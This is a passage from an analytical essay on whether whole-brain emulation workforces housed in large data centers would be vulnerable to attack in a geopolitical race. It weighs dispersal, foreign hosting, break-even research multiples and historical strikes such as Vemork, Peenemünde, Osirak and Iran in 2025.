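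Harrison writes that Soviet officials evacuated industry without any prior planning. Before the war they had talked of spreading industry into the interior, but it was always cheaper to expand where production was already concentrated. The Stockholm School of Economics paper *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, however, reports that planners had drawn up projects for moving important factories that were near the border, but had not foreseen a German advance so deep into the country.

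The Stockholm brief cites archives showing that 329 enterprises, or parts of them, restarted in the southern Urals alone. Evacuation trains sometimes waited for days on sidings while troop trains passed, and workers set up machines in the open before the walls were up. The new locations also lacked housing, food and electricity, according to Harrison.

Moving the chips would probably be the easy part of a similar evacuation today. If a truck carries ten racks, a thousand truckloads would empty a gigawatt campus. A lathe can perhaps run in a field for a few weeks, but a rack needs cooling and a strong electricity supply from the first minute. An emulation owner would therefore need a gigawatt supply already in place at the new site, whereas the Soviet Union could send factories to places without enough power and build the rest around them.

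### Sites in other countries

A state can also put some sites in allied countries, far from its main enemy or under another nuclear power's protection. MiroHost kept most of its clients online this way. For a small country, foreign sites may be the only ones out of enemy missile range.

The owner then depends on the host. Suppose that a site at home survives a war with probability *q*, a site abroad survives attack with probability *q*′, and the host lets the work continue with probability *h*. The site abroad is the better choice if

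h · q′ > q

If *q* is 50 percent and *q*′ is 90 percent, *h* must be above 56 percent. If several sites are in the same host country, its government can stop them all with a single decision.

Vogt and Kollars give the example of Johor, in southern Malaysia, where both American and Chinese companies have built data centers. They think China is unlikely to attack Malaysia, but in a wider war it might put diplomatic pressure on the country to deny American firms access to their machines. They also suggest that an invader of Taiwan might try to seize new AI data centers there intact. An emulation campus would be even more valuable to capture, because the invader might get the emulated scientists as well as the chips.

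Northern Europe offers cheap power and a cool climate. Vogt and Kollars mention an 840-megawatt Google campus in Norway, which could hold 30 emulations. They also warn that Russia could threaten data centers in the far north, so a site far from China may be close to another enemy. Amazon's sites in the Gulf were thousands of kilometers from the United States but within easy reach of Iran.

Wartime Germany had trouble with foreign production too. The Vichy government said it would not make aircraft for direct military use, so French factories mostly built trainers and transports. Germany lost these factories as the Allies advanced, and their deliveries fell from 1,285 aircraft in 1943 to 502 in 1944. The main foreign plants together made 3,322 aircraft in 1944, about 8 percent of German acceptances. France was a defeated country and not a willing ally, so it is a poor guide to how a friendly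 host would behave. But even a friendly host might hesitate to house a weapons program that could bring missiles down on its own territory.

### Before or after a crisis begins

Germany waited too long to disperse its industry. The Air Ministry finished a study of dispersal in 1942, but the High Command disliked it as defensive and industrialists objected to the cost. Germany did not order general dispersal until February 1944, after months of heavy raids. Dispersal still worked for a time because Germany had plenty of spare machines, as well as textile mills and tram sheds to house them, and because the Allies soon turned their bombers to other targets.

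An owner of emulations could not count on finding such buildings. New sites need grid connections and transformers, both of which can take years to obtain. xAI opened Colossus quickly because it used an existing factory and brought in its own generators, but a government could hardly repeat this at twenty sites during a crisis.

The government could move the emulations much faster than the hardware. The 36 emulations on a one-gigawatt campus could trade places with the ordinary AI work at five average AI data centers. If engineers had rehearsed the switch, the move might take a week. The country would need no new chips, and its AI customers would keep almost all their computing, though their work would run on the campus most likely to be bombed. The plan requires AI sites whose chips and internal networks can run emulations, so the government would have to set hardware standards years earlier.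 It also works only while ordinary AI sites outnumber the emulation campuses.

A rival that learned emulations were being spread over many sites would have reason to strike before the move was complete. Transferring them over existing fiber is hard to see from above, but building twenty new campuses is easy to see and would give the rival several years' notice of when its chance to attack would end.

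Owners would be most tempted to concentrate their emulations at the start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that 1 percent of the AI computing power forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. A first workforce of that size would fit on two campuses, and an owner in a hurry for results would probably build it that way. If the owner instead put five emulations at each of ten sites, each site would draw about 140 megawatts, which is below the size at which grid connections take longest. But the owner would have to choose this layout before it had any proof that the emulations were worth attacking.

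## Whether the vulnerability cancels the speed advantage

An emulation workforce that loses half its hardware may still do more research than its rival. How much hardware it can lose and still stay ahead depends on the output multiple, *k*, which is its monthly research output divided by its rival's. Nobody can measure *k* for a workforce that doesn't exist, so the break-even figures below use assumed values and are not forecasts.

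### How long the workforce needs

Suppose a race lasts *T* months and the rival does one unit of research a month, so it finishes with *T* units. The emulation workforce does *k* units a month. If a strike permanently stops its work in month *t*, it has done *kt* units, and this is more than the rival will do in the whole race if

t > T / k

If attacks remove only part of the capacity, let *L* be the average share lost over the race. The workforce finishes with *kT*(1 − *L*) units and falls level with its rival when

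L = 1 − 1/k

One complete outage has the same effect if it lasts for that share of the race. The table assumes a race of 24 months.

| Output multiple *k* | Work needed before a permanent stop | Average loss that cancels the lead | Single outage that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 months | 17% | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 50% | 12 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 80% | 19 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 90% | 22 months |
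| 50 | 2 weeks | 98% | 23.5 months |

An outage of six and a half months, such as Amazon's Gulf sites had suffered by mid-September, would more than cancel a speed advantage of *k* = 1.2. At *k* = 5, the workforce would still do more than 3.5 times as much research as its rival by the end of the race, even with the same outage.

A rival that keeps attacking can do more damage. If it disables one of thirty sites every week for two years and each takes six and a half months to repair, the average loss over the race is 81 percent, just enough to cancel a fivefold lead. With 27-day repairs, the average loss is about 13 percent and *k* falls only from 5 to 4.4. Both cases require 104 successful attacks.

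### Why staying ahead may not be enough

The attack may succeed even if the workforce finishes ahead, which these break-even times count as a failure, because the rival may only need to stop the owner from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the workforce runs undisturbed until month *t*, it is (*k* − 1)*t* months of the rival's research ahead. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union did, but that lead did not let it impose its will on Moscow. If a lead of four years' research is too small, a workforce with *k* = 5 has to work for more than a year before its lead could be decisive, and one with *k* = 50 for about a month. However, a new technology might give more power than a few early atomic bombs did.

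The model also counts all finished research as useful, but findings survive a strike only if the owner has sent them out and can build what they describe. A new missile usually needs months of corrections from the people who designed it, and after the strike those people are files on a disk. If only a share *u* of the work is usable without them, the break-even condition becomes

t > T / (ku)

If *k* = 5 and half the work is usable, the workforce needs 9.6 months instead of 4.8. If only a fifth is usable, it needs the full 24 months.

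In a long war, even usable designs go out of date. Both sides in Ukraine keep changing their drones and jammers in response to each other, so a country that stopped doing research would soon be fighting with equipment its enemy knew how to beat. But a country whose emulation workforce was destroyed would still have its human scientists, and if it had as many as its rival, its lead would stop growing but would not shrink.

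Compounding makes an early strike more damaging. Suppose that better designs fit more emulations onto the same machines, as in Shulman's equation, and that output doubles every six months. The workforce would then do 80 percent of its two-year total in the second year, so a strike at the end of the first year would prevent that much work, compared with 50 percent if output were constant.

Emulations could also use their speed to protect themselves. Mazarr argues that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack. Emulations running at five times human speed would have a much smaller advantage. They might design a cheaper interceptor in a few weeks, but factories would still have to build thousands. The emulations could probably help soonest with software, such as by finding flaws in the cooling controls of their own campus or fitting each emulation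 onto fewer chips.

The owner can attack too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, first models the race between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other. Later versions of the model add repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons". If both sides lose the same share of their research capacity, *k* doesn't change. A rival that starts a sabotage campaign therefore gains only if it does more damage than it suffers, and an owner with newer weapons might well win that exchange.

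### Whether *k* would exceed 1

All of this assumes that the workforce outproduces its rival. At 20,000 chips per emulation, it might not.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, predicts about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 18 million Dean predicted, and that the stock grows two- to threefold a year. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running by then, because new chips take months to install.

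The table shows how many emulations various stocks of chips could run. The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and those for China come from New York Times reporting quoted in the chip newsletter post *Weekly*.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Emulations | Human researchers matched at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.16 million | 58 | 290 |
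| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 87 | 435 |
| World, end of 2026 (forecast) | 40 million | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| World, end of 2027 (forecast) | 100 million | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The human research workforce is far larger. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,486 full-time researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million in a world population of about 8.1 billion. Europe and Northern America have 41 percent of them, about five million, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia have nearly the same number. The total has been growing by 4.4 percent a year, which adds about 10,000 researchers a week, roughly as many as all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could provide.

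More generous assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. A human researcher works perhaps 1,800 hours a year. An owner could run emulations around the clock by replacing tired ones with rested copies, getting nearly five times as much work from the same chips. If each emulation were also a copy of an exceptional scientist who does as much as ten ordinary ones, 2,000 emulations would match about 490,000 researchers. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia have five million researchers, so *k* would be 0.1.

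Faster thinking also helps less when research has to wait for experiments. If half of a project's time goes into tests that can't be sped up, researchers who think 5 times as fast finish it only about 1.7 times as fast, and those who think 1,000 times as fast finish it just under twice as fast. They can work on other projects while they wait, but a race often depends on a single project.

The multiple can exceed 1 in a narrow field. Each side may have only a thousand specialists working on a weapon or a new kind of chip. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had a few thousand staff in 1945. Against a project with a thousand researchers, 2,000 emulations at 5x would give *k* = 10. Few states could run that many emulations. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the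 United States took over that share of the 2026 stock, it could run about 1,400 emulations and reach *k* = 7. The chips Chinese companies had at the end of 2025 would give China less than a third of the output of a thousand-person project.

A government that took over all those chips would also have to switch off the AI models running on them, which might have done the same research better. Dean's forecast has a leading AI company using 6 percent of its hardware to run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. The same hardware would be enough for 45 to 60 emulations. The forecast for these AIs depends on the scenario's extremely fast progress and may be far too optimistic. But even a much weaker AI could give the rival more output per chip than emulations give their owner, in which case *k* would fall below 1 even without an attack.

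### Too big to hide

It seems plausible that the vulnerability matters most in a middle range, where emulations are cheap enough to be useful but still too costly to spread across many sites. A rough way to test this is to estimate the hardware needed for a given lead. At 5x human speed, each emulation does the work of five people, so an owner that wants *k* = 5 needs one emulation for every researcher the rival has in the race. The table gives the power this would require at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

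| Rival's researchers | 20,000 chips per emulation | 100 chips | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 GW | 140 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 100,000 | 2,800 GW | 14 GW | 140 MW |
| 5 million | 140,000 GW | 700 GW | 7 GW |

A workforce that needs 140 megawatts or less could fit into seven ordinary data centers, where a rival would have trouble finding it. One that needs 700 gigawatts or more is more than any state could build in the foreseeable future. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and projects about 370 by 2031. The three remaining cases need 7, 14 and 28 gigawatts. They would fill the same number of one-gigawatt campuses, which a rival can see from space.

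So the middle range exists, but it depends on how many researchers the rival has as well as how many chips each emulation needs. Emulations that run on a hundred chips each are easy to hide if the rival has a thousand researchers, but impossible to hide if it has a hundred thousand. A design that is safe in a race for one weapon could therefore be exposed in a race across all of science.

Hardware improvements would also change the range. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that more efficient algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for pushing AI beyond today's frontier. If the same happened to emulations, a strike on the large campuses would come too late to eliminate them. If a state with seven million single-chip emulations hid 100,000 of them in ordinary buildings, those 100,000 would do the work of half a million researchers.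 Bombing the campuses would greatly reduce the owner's lead but might still leave *k* above 1.

Emulations that run on a single chip would end the vulnerability only while one state had a monopoly on them, and the monopoly probably wouldn't last, because they are so easy to steal. Once the rival had emulations too, its research would grow with its hardware, and *k* would depend on which state had more chips, however few each emulation needed. A state with a hidden core of 100,000 emulations could not keep up with a rival running seven million on its own campuses. Both states would therefore need their large sites, and each would have reason to bomb the other's.

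### Striking before the lead exists

A rival that waits for proof of a large lead may wait too long. At *k* = 50, the workforce needs two weeks to do what the rival will do in two years, and about a month to gain four years' lead. No government is likely to detect the work, agree on what it means and organize a war in that time. The rival would have to attack before the emulations started work, while crews were still building the campus.

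Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect this temptation to an argument many writers have made since Thucydides, that states go to war when they see a rival growing faster than they are. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win. But they also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks fairly simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and that other scholars expect espionage to erode any lead. If these scholars are right, the rival has less reason to fear waiting, though leaders who wrongly fear a first strike may still attack first in a crisis.

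Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make preventive war more likely when a state is developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper on the same question, which found the danger greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger also grows if they expect fast change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders who believed in a very high *k* would meet all of these conditions, so the emulations that need the least time would also attract the earliest attack.

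Bombing a data center while it is under construction has practical advantages. The chips may not have arrived, so the attacker destroys less property and erases nobody's memories. The site has no emulations to defend it and has produced no weapons. But the attacker would be starting a war over a technology not yet shown to work, and nuclear weapons may protect the territory it strikes. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress in AI could ever be good enough to justify this, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" at which to strike. Emulation would provide at least one public milestone, since a state that saw its rival emulate a mouse would know that a human emulation was closer, though perhaps still decades away.

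Some people already propose attacks of this kind against AI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Washington think tank CNAS suggested strikes on Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first. It says CNAS published the proposal in September 2026 and many critics called it reckless.

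The threat of attack could also reduce *k* without a strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states hold back because their projects are easy to sabotage. An owner that feared an attack on its emulations might run only half of them or let foreign inspectors in. If it cut its output from five times its rival's to twice, it would lose as much research as if bombs had destroyed 60 percent of its hardware.

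### Attacks on human research programs

States have attacked one another's research programs before. Most of the work in those programs was also concentrated in a few laboratories or plants, and a few dozen specialists knew how to do it.

| Target | What the attackers destroyed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Vemork, Norway, 1943 | Heavy water plant and stock | A few months after the sabotage; production there ended after the bombing |
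| Peenemünde, Germany, 1943 | Housing, workshops, some engineers | A few weeks to about two months |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor not yet in operation | Disputed, possibly none |
| Iran, 2025 | Enrichment plants, at least 14 scientists | A few months to several years |

The Vemork plant made heavy water, which German physicists needed for the type of reactor they were trying to build. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs destroyed the production cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The plant was working again within months, but American planes bombed it in November and Germany then gave up making heavy water there. In February 1944 resistance fighters sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock. After the war Kurt Diebner, who had led one of the German reactor groups, blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for Germany's failure to build a working reactor in time. The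 loss probably did not delay a German atomic bomb, because the army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war.

German engineers were developing the V-2 rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, when nearly 600 British bombers attacked in August 1943. The bombers aimed partly at the housing, to kill the engineers. They killed Walter Thiel, who was in charge of the rocket's engine, but most of the senior staff survived. The raid also killed hundreds of foreign laborers. Germany moved rocket production into the tunnels at Nordhausen and fired its first V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944.

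Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. The raid was a complete military success, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Skeptics add that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of foreign fuel if it had tried. If so, the raid created a larger danger than the one it removed.

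Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the nuclear center at Tuwaitha after the raid. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the case to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Israel killed nuclear scientists during the June 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment plants. Its ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more and expected their deaths to set the program back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialized in nuclear proliferation, thought the next generation of students could work from the surviving blueprints.

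Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys nuclear programs that other states had bombed or considered bombing, and calls such attacks relatively rare. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that they may halt a program temporarily, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It warns that states with advanced programs may respond by intensifying them.

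Most of these delays are too short to cancel a large lead. At *k* = 5, the rival needs a 19-month outage in a two-year race, and only the longer estimates for Iran reach that. At *k* = 1.2, it needs four months, which is within the range of delays from several of these attacks.

Bombing would affect an emulation program differently, however. The engineers who survived Peenemünde could resume work in borrowed offices the next week, with paper and whatever they remembered. Emulated engineers could not work until they had replacement chips, so the same damage would stop more of the work. But if a backup survived, an attacker could not eliminate an emulated engineer for good, as the British did when they killed Thiel. Killing the human technicians who run the machines might do more lasting harm.

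A reaction like Iraq's is also less likely in an all-out race. Iraq could multiply its staff by ten because it had been making only a modest effort, while a state that had already put most of its chips into emulations would have little left to add. Such a reaction is more likely if the attacker strikes early. If a foreign government bombed a company that was running a few emulations for medical research, because it suspected a weapons program, the company's government might then start one in tunnels, with a much larger budget.

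### Fifty emulations or seven thousand

An attacker has the best chance of canceling the speed advantage when emulations are new. If a first workforce of 50 emulations on two campuses does the work of 250 people, and a rival has 200 specialists on the same problem, then *k* is 1.25, and a five-month outage in a two-year race is enough to cancel the lead. The rival could cause one by destroying the transformers at both sites, if the owner had no spares. If it also burned the computer halls, the owner would need a million new chips. If getting them took a year, the emulations would do less than two-thirds as much work over the whole race as the rival's specialists. The campuses would cost the owner $2 million an hour while they were running.

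The owner's best case comes later, if engineers can compress each emulation to 100 chips without damaging its ability to learn. One gigawatt would then run 7,000 emulations, which could do the work of 35,000 people. Against a project with a thousand researchers, *k* would be 35. The owner could divide the workforce among fifty ordinary data centers on different power grids and keep snapshots in several of them. To cancel the lead, the rival would have to keep 49 of the fifty out of action for nearly the whole two years, inside a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A national blackout would have to last almost as long to cancel the lead.

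Existing cost estimates favor the attacker, because nobody has shown that an emulation can run on a hundred chips and still be a useful scientist. The same estimates also imply that the first fifty emulations would do so little research that a rival might reasonably decide not to start a war over them.
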